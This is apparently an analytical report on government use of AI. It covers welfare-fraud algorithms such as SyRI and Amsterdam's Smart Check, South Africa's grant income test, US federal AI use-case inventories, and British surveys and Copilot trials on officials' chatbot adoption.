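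SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, allowed public bodies to combine records on subjects such as work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts to produce a list of people who might deserve investigation for fraud. Cities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Before the rules took effect in 2014, the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, warned that they covered almost any personal data one could think of. Parliament had already passed the underlying law without a debate.

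Civil society groups and two well-known writers sued. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, so the judges could not check how it worked or whether it discriminated. They also could not verify the state's claim that the system did not learn from data. The court accepted that the government could use new technology against benefit fraud and did not forbid risk scoring, but it required stronger safeguards and more openness than this law provided. The government did not appeal.

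### South Africa's bank test

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults the pandemic had left without work. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), legal scholar Mark Gaffley treats the grant as a warning about AI, but the grant's main test does not need machine learning. Software adds up the money that arrived in an applicant's bank account that month, and the applicant is ineligible if the total is above R624.

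The test counts deposits regardless of their purpose, so a man with no income fails it if his sister sends him R700 to pass on to their grandmother. SASSA, the agency that pays the grant, also checks applicants against government databases, such as tax, student aid and unemployment insurance records, which are often out of date. University researchers estimated in 2021 that old unemployment data could lead the agency to reject about 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. Applicants could appeal, but the rules barred new evidence. Roberts (2026) reported that, at a hearing that year, the organisations challenging the system cited a database error rate of 33% and said that 99% of appeals had failed.

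Rules that took effect in April 2022 made online application compulsory, lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 and let the bank result override the databases. Applications fell from over 15.8 million in March to just over 8.1 million in April, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Automation can't explain the whole fall, because the income limit dropped at the same time. A legal challenge by Black Sash, a civil rights organisation, later pushed the limit up to R624.

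In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), High Court judge Leonard Twala found the bank and database checks unfair and unreasonable. The government estimated that about 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify but budgeted for only 10.5 million. The two organisations that sued argued that the National Treasury had pressed the social development department to create obstacles so that the grant would stay within budget. The Treasury replied that a grant of this size needs protection against fraud and that no other test was as reliable. It also warned that excluding loans and gifts from income could raise the cost by up to R60 billion a year.

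Twala agreed that the grant needed safeguards. But he concluded that the government kept using the bank test to reduce the number of recipients and save money, even though SASSA had called the test a blunt instrument in its own reports. If he is right, the government carried out a decision about the national budget by refusing millions of applications, each for what appeared to be an individual reason.

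He allowed the government to appeal because of the case's "complexity and seriousness", allAfrica reported in March 2025. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the government now said that complying with Twala's order could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges asked whether the online system shut out people without phones or digital skills. The court had still not ruled by 25 November, Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. About 8 million people were receiving the grant. The delay also held up policymaking, because the Treasury had insisted that plans for permanent basic income support wait for the judgment.

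### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's welfare officials knew about the problems with earlier Dutch systems when they began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city had once used a Fraud Scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as signs of risk. Smart Check was meant to replace caseworkers in deciding which new welfare applications to send to investigators. More than half of the investigations caseworkers requested found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them, saving an estimated €2.4 million a year.

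The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature contributed to a score. The old parole table also showed this, but here an algorithm had worked out the points. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model used 15 features and sent applications scoring above 0.56 for further investigation. The features included a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

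The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes three human steps after an application was flagged. One employee checked whether it deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. Staff also received training to guard against automation bias.

To test the first version, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports compared its results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in several ways:

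| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing wrong who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden the groups equally.

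It could not have satisfied every measure of fairness. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with 300 faulty applications in the first and 100 in the second. In both groups, a model catches 60% of the faulty applications and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. It flags 180 people rightly and 70 wrongly in the first group, and 60 rightly and 90 wrongly in the second. Someone with a correct application is equally likely to be flagged in either group, but 28% of the flags are wrong in the first group and 60% in the second. Making those two percentages equal would mean catching a smaller share of one group's faulty applications or wrongly flagging correct applications at different rates. Choosing between these kinds of fairness is a policy decision, which officials made here while building a casework tool.

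The city tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to people with Western nationalities whose cases had deserved investigation and people with non-Western nationalities whose cases had not, and less weight to everyone else. In tests, the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. The city also tested its caseworkers and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

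The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee that includes people on benefits, objected in March 2022 that only about 3% of welfare applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. The base-rate example supports this objection, although the model was also meant to catch errors that weren't fraud. Elected city council members heard about the project only in March 2023, shortly before the live pilot.

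Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while the Algorithm Register gives April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was not noticeably better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

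The threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applications, which would explain the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold could have solved the problem. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance because there were so few applications.

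Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model, but he could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with so much bias. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

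When the pilot ended, caseworkers resumed the first check, although the city's own tests had found their decisions to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times, the Pulitzer Center reported in 2025. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, last updated in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at spotting applications that need investigation.

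## What government inventories of AI systems count, 2020 to 2026

Amsterdam's register, which lists Smart Check, is an example of a use-case inventory, a published list of the AI systems that a government says it uses or is developing. Many governments now keep one. Inventories are a better guide than court cases to where AI is common, because they include routine systems, such as email sorters, that rarely lead to lawsuits. Researchers have therefore counted entries to see which parts of government use the most AI. Most counts found more AI in services and administration than in policymaking, but an early American count had a different result.

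### The American survey of 2020

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies make decisions, commissioned that count. In *Government by Algorithm*, Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) started with about 300 federal agencies and dropped those with fewer than 400 employees and those in defence and intelligence, which left 142. Between January and August 2019 they searched the web for signs that each agency was planning, testing or using machine learning in its main work. They found 157 uses at 64 agencies, but only 53 of the uses were in full operation.

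Engstrom and colleagues sorted the uses by task and found that "regulatory research, analysis and monitoring" was the largest group and adjudication the smallest. They defined the largest group as tools that collect or analyse information to inform an agency's policymaking, which sounds like high-level work. This seems to count against the view that AI entered government through decisions on individual claims and later spread up to policy.

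Their examples are more modest. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau analysed complaints from the public about financial firms. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used software to sort written descriptions of workers' injuries into standard categories so that statisticians could count them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analysed reports of harm from medicines.

If many patients on the same drug report liver damage to the FDA, officials might investigate the manufacturer, which would be casework, or tighten the safety rules for a whole class of drugs, which would be a decision at the top of government. The software spots the pattern but doesn't make either decision. None of the three tools compares policy options or forecasts the effects of a new rule. Judging by these examples, most of the group is monitoring and belongs to the middle of government, although policymakers may later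 use the evidence it supplies.

Enforcement, another of the survey's groups, also falls largely between policy and casework, because most of its tools help officials decide whom to examine. The survey suggests that in 2019 American federal agencies used machine learning more for monitoring and sorting than for deciding what someone was entitled to, but it doesn't establish that AI reached policy advice first.

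Engstrom and colleagues counted only machine learning and left out software with fixed rules, which probably made adjudication look smaller than it was. Robodebt and the Dutch student-grant computer would not have qualified even if a US federal agency had run them, so a count like this can miss a lot of automated casework. The groups also overlap, because 24 uses got more than one label. For instance, a tool that analyses consumer complaints counted as both analysis and engagement with the public.

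### What the OECD counted

The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* divides its 200 examples among 11 functions of government, such as taxation and justice. Public services, civic participation and justice have the most examples, and policy evaluation has few. The report also sorts the examples by activity. Services to the public account for the most, internal operations for nearly as many, and oversight and policymaking for fewer.

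Some of this gap is to be expected because, as the OECD points out, services and internal operations make up most of what government organisations do. The OECD also says that many governments are cautious about using AI in policy decisions or lack the skills for it.

The ranking by function also counts some policy work under other functions. Civic participation, one of the three largest functions, includes sorting public responses to government plans, as the Timms Review did with evidence on disability benefits. The OECD found most of its policymaking examples in civic participation and in the design and enforcement of regulation. In these examples, officials used AI to process evidence and comments or to run simulations and forecasts.

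Two larger collections give policymaking a bigger share. The European Commission's database had nearly 1,500 uses in March 2025, and one for Latin America and the Caribbean had about 700. The largest category was public services and engagement in Europe and enforcement in Latin America. The category that the OECD considers closest to policymaking, "analysis, monitoring, and regulatory research", held about 20 to 30% of the uses in each. The share that is policy analysis is probably smaller, because this category has almost the same name as the largest group in the American survey and presumably contains the same mixture.

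The OECD warns that its findings are "not generalisable to the broader universe of AI efforts in government". Its analysts found their examples through desk research and talks with officials, and governments may have reported more about some functions than others. The findings roughly agree with the two larger databases, which is some reassurance. Still, the functions with the most examples tend to be the ones citizens can see, and the OECD thinks this may be partly because political leaders want to show results.

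### The American inventory of 2025

The US government requires its agencies to report their AI. Donald Trump ordered the first inventories in December 2020, and Congress later put the requirement into law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, sets the rules and combines the agencies' lists. *From the firm- to the application-level*, a 2026 paper on AI in organisations, describes the result as close to a census, because agencies must report whatever AI they use rather than choosing only good examples. This is an advantage over the OECD's collection, though the exceptions are large.

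The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries. That is five times the number for 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tabulation of OMB's file, gives the number of entries by topic. Seven of the topics were:

| Topic | Entries | Share of all 3,611 |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 758 | 21.0% |
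| Administrative functions | 424 | 11.7% |
| Information technology | 394 | 10.9% |
| Law enforcement | 285 | 7.9% |
| Health and medical | 272 | 7.5% |
| Service delivery | 150 | 4.2% |
| Benefits processing | 56 | 1.6% |

The true shares may be higher, because agencies left the topic blank for many entries. A few departments account for most of the law enforcement and health uses. Brookings counted 256 law enforcement uses reported by Justice and Homeland Security together, and 255 health uses reported by Veterans Affairs and Health and Human Services. At the Social Security Administration, 17 of the 33 entries support services or benefit payments.

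Benefits processing therefore looks tiny, much as adjudication did in 2020. But a system that handles millions of claims and a prototype that three scientists are trying out can each count as one entry. Policymaking is not among the tabulation's twelve topics, so an agency might file a tool for comparing draft rules under administration, "other" or the subject of the rules.

Only 1,040 of the 3,611 entries were systems in operation. Agencies were piloting another 440, and 1,479 were still in development or on order. Another 314 had been retired but were still listed, because an agency must keep a discontinued tool on the list for one more year. The remaining 338 fit none of these stages in the tabulation.

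### Which uses count as high-impact

Agencies labelled 445 entries, about 12%, as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. This label is the inventory's closest measure of how much decisions depend on AI. Law enforcement accounts for 130 of the 445, or 29%, far above its share of the whole inventory. Veterans Affairs has 215 high-impact uses and the Justice Department 114, while Health and Human Services labelled only two of its 447 entries high-impact.

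The label covers more than decisions on claims. Veterans Affairs applied it to a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for call centres, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*.

The definition of AI that agencies had to flag also became narrower. In 2024, under the Biden administration, it covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The Trump administration replaced this with a test of whether the AI was the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries from before and after the change and found that 32 had lost their flag and eight had gained one. The 32 included tools that sort threats for FBI field offices. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

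Agencies put another 110 entries in a new class for uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but the agency decided were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, because it usually informs a person who then decides. Agencies also have a reason to avoid the high-impact label, because it brings extra duties. Several changed their inventories around the April 2026 deadline for meeting those duties, and some removed the label from certain uses. Many of the entries that kept the label lack the required details about safeguards.

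The test is even harder to apply to policy work. A minister or cabinet secretary who relies on an AI summary of the evidence will also have read other papers and talked to advisers, so hardly anyone would call the summary the principal basis for the resulting decision. The 445 high-impact entries therefore probably underrepresent AI use at the top of government.

### Why the totals disagree

Brookings and Government Executive both count 3,611 entries for 2025, but they differ on how many agencies listed uses and how much the total grew in a year. Brookings reports 41 agencies and 69% growth, while Government Executive reports 56 agencies and 105% growth.

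The growth figures differ because OMB published the 2024 inventory before all the agencies had sent in their lists. On 17 December, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. By 23 January, the updated version (2025) listed 2,133 uses from 41. The 376 added uses came from four late agencies, with 240 from Justice, 66 from Transportation, 54 from Education and 16 from the National Credit Union Administration. The rise to 3,611 is about 105% from the first total and 69% from the second. The 69% figure is better because the 105% figure leaves the Justice Department's 240 uses out of the 2024 total.

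The number of agencies probably depends on what counts as a submission. An agency can file an inventory that lists only ordinary commercial software. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that staff used commercial products, such as Microsoft's Copilot for drafting documents and summarising long reports, but that the agency had no other AI to declare. Such an inventory adds nothing to the 3,611 entries, which would explain how 56 agencies could submit inventories while only 41 appear in the combined list.

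Even the 69% increase in entries overstates how much more AI the government was using. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research uses it had previously left out. The total for all other agencies rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or 51%. NASA's entries also made science the largest topic.

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, also grew as a share of the inventories. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO found that 11 agencies' generative AI entries rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while their total AI entries roughly doubled, from 571 to 1,110. Generative AI's share therefore rose from about 6% to 25%.

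### Testing the federal, state and city comparison

These totals help to check Dedyaev's claim that American federal bodies use AI mostly for surveillance, enforcement and oversight, while cities use it mostly to help residents. He chose ten cases at each level of government. He classed a system as control if it mainly detects violations, monitors people, imposes penalties or restricts access to services, and as support if it mainly improves services, prevents problems or reduces paperwork. His own tables come out as follows:

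| Level | Control | Support | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| State | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| City | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The federal result is very weak because it depends on how one system is classified. The five control systems include the Postal Service's mail sorter, which helps staff find lost parcels. Classifying it as a support system leaves four control systems and five support systems, which removes the pattern. Dedyaev also gives the same speed, 231 parcels a second, for the mail sorter and for a customs system that looks for contraband, so at least one of those descriptions may be wrong.

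Two of the ten entries in the state group, from Colorado and Texas, are laws about AI rather than AI systems, and three more belong to counties or a city's downtown authority rather than to states. The city result is clearer, with eight of ten in support, but Dedyaev notes that city governments like to show off their successes, and helpful projects are easier to show off than debt collection. He doesn't present the thirty cases as a representative sample.

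In OMB's much longer list, law enforcement makes up only 8% of federal entries. Some control systems are listed under other topics, such as tax, but control still seems unlikely to be the most common federal use. The claim has more support among high-impact uses, where law enforcement makes up at least 29% of entries.

Dedyaev's distinction between control and support is separate from the one between policy and casework. New York State's labour department scores unemployment claims for fraud and can suspend or refuse payment, often before a person has looked at the file. Los Angeles County predicts which households are likely to lose their homes and contacts them to offer help. Dedyaev classes the first as control and the second as support, but both are casework. None of his thirty cases is mainly a tool for comparing policies or drafting rules, though because of how the cases were chosen,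 this is weak evidence about how common such tools are.

### What the inventories leave out

Agencies describe their own systems, sometimes incompletely or inconsistently. GAO examined the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies and told 15 to add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, a 2026 paper on how to detect AI in official documents, cites independent audits that found substantial underreporting and inconsistent categories. It also distinguishes the AI that an agency formally acknowledges from the AI its staff routinely use.

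*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) examines how agencies reclassified and redescribed the same AI between 2023 and 2025 as the reporting rules changed. A rise or fall in one category may therefore come from new wording rather than new software.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most research from the inventory. Agencies may also withhold an entry from the public if the law protects it, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. The public inventory could therefore omit AI used in both strategy and casework, since defence and intelligence agencies advise on strategy and also make decisions about individual people.

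Brookings points out that the inventory also leaves out the AI projects of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration launched in early 2025 to find waste and fraud in federal programmes. This omission matters when asking who ordered the use of AI, because DOGE's push came from the White House and reached into agencies' daily operations.

Inventories also omit old tools that officials no longer think of as AI, and the OECD suspects that this happens most in fields that have used them for a long time, such as taxation. If officials regard scoring formulas like the US tax agency's as ordinary office software, an inventory will miss some of the longest-running automation in government, most of it at the lower and middle levels of decision-making.

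Another reason chatbots barely appear in the inventories is that OMB lets an agency report 20 common uses of commercial AI once for the whole organisation, outside the main list, however many offices have them. These uses include writing first drafts of documents and briefings, summarising long reports and searching for agency information. Caseworkers do some of this work, but it is a large part of a policy adviser's job, so the rule probably hides more AI use in policy work than in casework. For example, a fraud score for benefit claims gets its own line in the inventory, but a hundred advisers who draft their briefings with a chatbot may not add one.

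The inventories leave out a large amount of AI use. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that more than three-quarters of the biggest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. Staff surveys are needed to find out how many of those employees use the chatbots, and for what.

### Tools per person

A simple count of systems also ignores how many people do each kind of work. If a government has 60 AI tools for 20,000 caseworkers and 20 for 1,000 policy staff, casework has more tools in total, but policy work has more per person.

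| | Casework | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| AI tools | 60 | 20 |
| Tools per 1,000 staff | 3 | 20 |

Casework has three times as many tools as policy work, but policy staff have nearly seven times as many tools per person as caseworkers. A government with many more caseworkers than policy advisers could easily have an inventory of mostly casework tools even if its advisers had taken up AI faster.

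Dividing by staff can also mislead, because some tools have far more users than others. Suppose each of the 20 policy tools is a specialised model with five users, while one of the 60 casework tools is a screen that every caseworker opens in the morning. Then at most 100 of the 1,000 policy staff use their tools, compared with all 20,000 caseworkers, and casework is ahead again. If the government then buys everyone a chatbot, and 700 policy staff (70%) and 4,000 caseworkers (20%) start using it, the main list under OMB's rules could still have 60 casework tools and 20 policy tools.

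The US government's inventory lacks the data to do this calculation properly. OMB's questionnaire covers an entry's purpose, outputs, supplier and stage of development, but not how many employees use the tool, how many members of the public it affects or who requested it. The separate lists of commercial software include some numbers. The Trade Commission reported between 1 and 100 licences or users for each of its tools, and the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* offers a spreadsheet with estimated licence counts. A licence shows that an employee can open a chatbot, but not whether she uses it to write policy or refuse a claim.

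## Which officials took up chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Surveys of officials fill some gaps in the inventories because they record whether individual officials find that AI helps with their work. Some of the largest are British. In autumn 2025, staff at the Treasury and the science department were much more likely to report saving time with AI than staff in the departments that pay benefits and collect taxes. By this measure, policy departments were ahead of those that handle routine casework, whereas most inventories list more AI in services and administration than in policymaking.

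### Starting without a project

A fraud-scoring project such as Amsterdam's Smart Check takes years, a budget and approval, but officials could try ChatGPT in a web browser, without telling anyone, as soon as OpenAI released it in November 2022. Makridis points out in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, an article for the polling company Gallup, that such tools are cheap and take little training, so staff can experiment even where their employer has no AI programme.

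Some officials took up chatbots against instructions. In *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026), one British civil servant recalled that the first message from senior staff was "Do not use". A senior official who had run AI programmes in several departments told Bowie that many colleagues used ChatGPT on their own phones.

That is one man's impression, but surveys by the think tank Re:State also found a lot of use of public AI products. In 2025, 41% of the civil servants who used AI relied only on tools their employer provided and 24% only on public products, which leaves about 35% who presumably used both. A year later, 62% relied only on employer tools and 13% only on public products, according to Re:State's *Why we should listen to the civil servants* (2026). The share using public products at least some of the time therefore fell from about 59% to about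 38%. Many officials seem to have started using AI before they were given an approved tool.

Managers still influenced who started. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, tried the paid version of Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. It gave licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues. DWP (2026) found that several users had applied because their manager encouraged them, and that demonstrations by early users made others want a licence. Most people (89%) learned by exploring the tool themselves, and 61% learned from colleagues.

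Makridis found a similar pattern in US public-sector organisations that had adopted AI, where 65% of employees with supportive managers used it at least several times a week, compared with 37% of those with less supportive managers. Encouragement probably helps, though managers may also be keener on AI in offices where it is more useful.

This kind of adoption leaves few records. In May 2026 Northern Ireland's infrastructure minister told an Assembly member that the department held no information on individual use of AI. According to the reply (McGlone, 2026, *AQW 45093/22-27*), all staff had a basic version of Copilot and 109 had the full version. The minister also noted that Google and Bing now include AI features, so an official looking up a statistic may use AI without having decided to.

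### Hours saved, by department

The Civil Service People Survey is the British government's annual questionnaire for its own staff. In autumn 2025 it drew 343,961 responses from 102 organisations, a response rate of 59%, and for the first time it included questions about AI. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026) gives as its headline result that 27% thought AI tools had saved them an hour or more a week. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) gives results for more organisations.

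| Organisation | Staff who said AI saved them an hour or more a week |
|---|---|
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 57% |
| HM Treasury | At least 50% |
| Department for Business and Trade | At least 50% |
| Median of all 102 organisations | 27% |
| HM Revenue and Customs | 22% |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 22% |
| Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service | 6.5% |

The 27% is the median of the organisations' scores, though news reports have treated it as the share of all respondents. The Cabinet Office works out a percentage for each organisation and takes the middle one, so a small regulator counts as much as the tax authority. This matters because five departments employ about two-thirds of all civil servants, according to Kerlogue's *All respondents results*. Bowie gives a figure of around 26%, which is probably the share of all respondents and happens to be close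 to the median.

The gap between the Treasury and the benefits department (DWP) is large, and there were enough responses that it is unlikely to be chance. But the figures don't separate staff by job. DWP's 22% combines the advisers who worked on the disability benefit rules with the staff who decide claims. The science department's 57% covers many technical specialists as well as policy advisers, because the Government Digital Service was part of the department.

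The question also measures people's estimates of the time they saved, rather than how much they used chatbots. A caseworker who asks a chatbot about one claim every working day and saves five minutes each time saves 25 minutes a week, so she would not count towards the 22%, even if the chatbot's answers affected every one of those claims.

The government has not yet published results for 2026. They may appear in early 2027, since last year's came out in late February (Cabinet Office, *Civil Service People Survey*, 2026).

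The newest figures come from Re:State's *Alternative People Survey*, which had 1,747 responses in 2026. It found that 82% of respondents were using AI, up from 30% the year before, when the sample was 1,265 according to Re:State's *Launching the Alternative People Survey 2026*. Both samples are tiny next to the official survey's, and the people who chose to answer may have differed from one year to the next. There is also reason to doubt the 30% figure, because another survey of British officials, from August and September 2025, found that 63% had used AI at work. That survey covered mostly senior people and counted anyone who had used AI, not only current users, but the gap is still wide. AI use has almost certainly risen a lot, since departments have given chatbots to most of their staff, but it may not have nearly tripled in a year.

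### Senior and junior staff

The 63% figure comes from a survey of members of the FDA, a British trade union for managers and professionals in public service. For *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, Otto and Donaghy (2026) analysed answers from 2,067 members and held focus groups with 30 civil servants. Another 26% of members had not used AI themselves but knew of colleagues who had.

Among respondents who had come across AI at work, 75% mentioned processing documents and information, 65% managing meetings, 55% help with writing and 25% technical or analytical work. Nine in ten cited only basic, personal uses. Of all respondents, 27% had tried to use AI to improve how their team worked, and 18% had seen colleagues take up their idea.

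Otto and Donaghy found that members in junior roles, and those outside London, were less likely to use AI. This fits the idea that chatbots spread from the top, but "junior" here mostly means junior managers. Of the 1,478 people whose grade was recorded, 1,141 (77%) were at Grade 7 or above, where officials often lead a team or a policy area. The lowest grade listed, apart from graduate trainees, was higher executive officer, which is already a junior management grade. The clerical staff who process most claims hardly appear, so the survey provides very little evidence about caseworkers.

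Gallup's figures by rank cover American employees of every rank across the whole economy, not just government. They measure frequent use of AI, defined as a few times a week or more. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* provides the figures for 2023 and the second quarter of 2026. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* provides those for employers that provide AI, based on a February 2026 survey of 23,717 employees.

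| Rank | All employers, 2023 | All employers, mid-2026 | Employers that provide AI, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 17% | 51% | 67% |
| Managers | 15% | 36% | 52% |
| Staff who manage nobody | 9% | 26% | 46% |

Between 2023 and 2026, frequent AI use roughly tripled among both leaders and staff who manage nobody. The gap between the two groups grew from 8 to 25 percentage points, but leaders remained nearly twice as likely to use AI frequently.

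In the last column, which covers people whose employers provided AI, leaders were only about one and a half times as likely as other staff to use it frequently. Unequal access may therefore explain some of the difference in the economy as a whole, but a 21-point gap remained among people with employer-provided AI.

Applying these numbers to a government department would be risky. In the wider economy, the leader may run a chain of shops while other staff serve customers or stack shelves. A benefits caseworker spends much of the day reading documents and writing letters at a computer, so the gap between her and a policy adviser could be smaller.

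Makridis reports Gallup figures for the American public sector, which are not broken down by rank. In late 2025, 43% of public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 41% in the private sector. The public-sector figure had been 17% in mid-2023. Frequent use was more common in the private sector, at 25% compared with 21%. Only 37% of public-sector employees thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% in the private sector, which is further evidence that many officials began using AI without much of a plan from above.

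### The Copilot trials

In two British trials, officials were given Copilot and then asked what difference it had made. The larger ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024 and involved 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. The main finding of the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) was that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

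That average came from 7,115 survey responses. People chose a range, such as half an hour to an hour, and the analysts took the middle of it, with 60 minutes as the maximum. There was no comparison group. Respondents seem to have been keener on Copilot than other licence holders. Only 2% of respondents had not used it at all, but at any time about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If the people who did not use Copilot also skipped the survey, the average for all 20,000 would be lower than 26 minutes.

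Time savings were similar across grades, but staff in the middle gained somewhat more. Those from senior executive officer to Grade 6, roughly the middle managers, saved an average of more than 29 minutes a day. Average agreement with the survey's list of benefits was about 55% in the middle grades, compared with about 45% among the most senior officials and in two of the lower grades. Only 14 people in the most junior grade responded, so their result means little. Most grades saved the most time on drafting documents, while the top two grades found Copilot most useful for working with others in Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages.

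More surprisingly, satisfaction was highest in project delivery and in operational delivery, the profession that includes caseworkers and others who deal with the public. About three-quarters of users in those two professions agreed that Copilot made them more productive. Policy teams had more trouble with Copilot, and some of their staff doubted whether they should be using it. It handled nuance poorly, as it did sources that contained several conflicting opinions, and such sources make up much of the evidence a policy adviser has to read.

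This counts against the idea that chatbots are naturally better suited to the top of government. The caseworkers who got licences may have been unusual, since each organisation decided how to distribute its own. Still, the trial suggests that operational staff who have the tool like it at least as much as policy staff do. The models behind Copilot have improved greatly since 2024, so the complaints about nuance may be out of date.

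DWP's own trial, from October 2024 to March 2025, had a better design. The department gave out 3,549 licences and surveyed 1,716 of the holders, along with 2,535 staff without a licence, matched to the users by grade and business area. Analysts then used regression to adjust for differences in jobs, personal characteristics and enthusiasm for AI. They estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

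Using a comparison group seems to have lowered DWP's estimate considerably. When the department asked users how much time they saved, 30% said more than an hour a day, 33% said between 30 and 60 minutes, and 27% said less than 30 minutes. By the Government Digital Service's method of taking midpoints, those answers average about 37 minutes, nearly twice the department's estimate. The two figures come from different survey questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people overestimate the time they save.

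Even the 19-minute figure is uncertain. Nobody had measured how long the tasks took before the trial, all the data came from staff reports, and the volunteers may have differed from other staff in ways the analysts could not see. DWP gave licences only to central office staff, so the trial provides no evidence about jobcentre staff who deal with claimants.

### Desk work, access and appointments

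Kemp attributes the gap by rank to leaders and managers doing more writing, planning and analysis at a desk, which current AI tools are good at. *AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026), a study of the American federal workforce, offers some indirect support. It uses existing scores for how exposed each occupation is to AI, meaning how closely its tasks match what AI can do. For every quarter from early 2019 to late 2024, it averages these scores across each agency, weighting each occupation by its share of the agency's staff.

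Occupation scores are fixed in this study, so an agency's average score changes only when its mix of jobs changes. For example, an agency with 50 maintenance workers scored at 0.4 and 50 analysts scored at 0.8 would average 0.60. If ten maintenance workers retired and the agency hired ten analysts, the average would rise to 0.64, even if nobody used AI.

Pieroni and Rossello Roig found that when an agency's AI exposure rose by 0.1, the share of its staff in routine jobs fell by about three percentage points, or about two in another version of the calculation. The jobs that agencies were adding therefore tended to be more exposed to AI than the routine jobs they were losing. Pieroni and Rossello Roig theorize that AI might replace people at lower levels, where work follows rules, and assist experts higher up. Their data can't test this because, as they acknowledge, the exposure scores measure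 what AI could do, not whether anyone uses it. The study also counts both manual and clerical work as routine, so it groups claims clerks with mechanics, even though the clerks may be far more exposed.

Unequal access is a simpler explanation, and there is direct evidence for it. DWP's trial left out its jobcentre staff. All DWP staff received a free version in April 2025, but it could not search the department's own documents. When the People Survey went out that autumn, central staff had had access for several months longer than jobcentre staff, and some had a better tool. The FDA's general secretary, Dave Penman, also complained that the rollout was inconsistent between departments (Civil Service World, *Civil servants should be more involved in shaping AI adoption, report says*).

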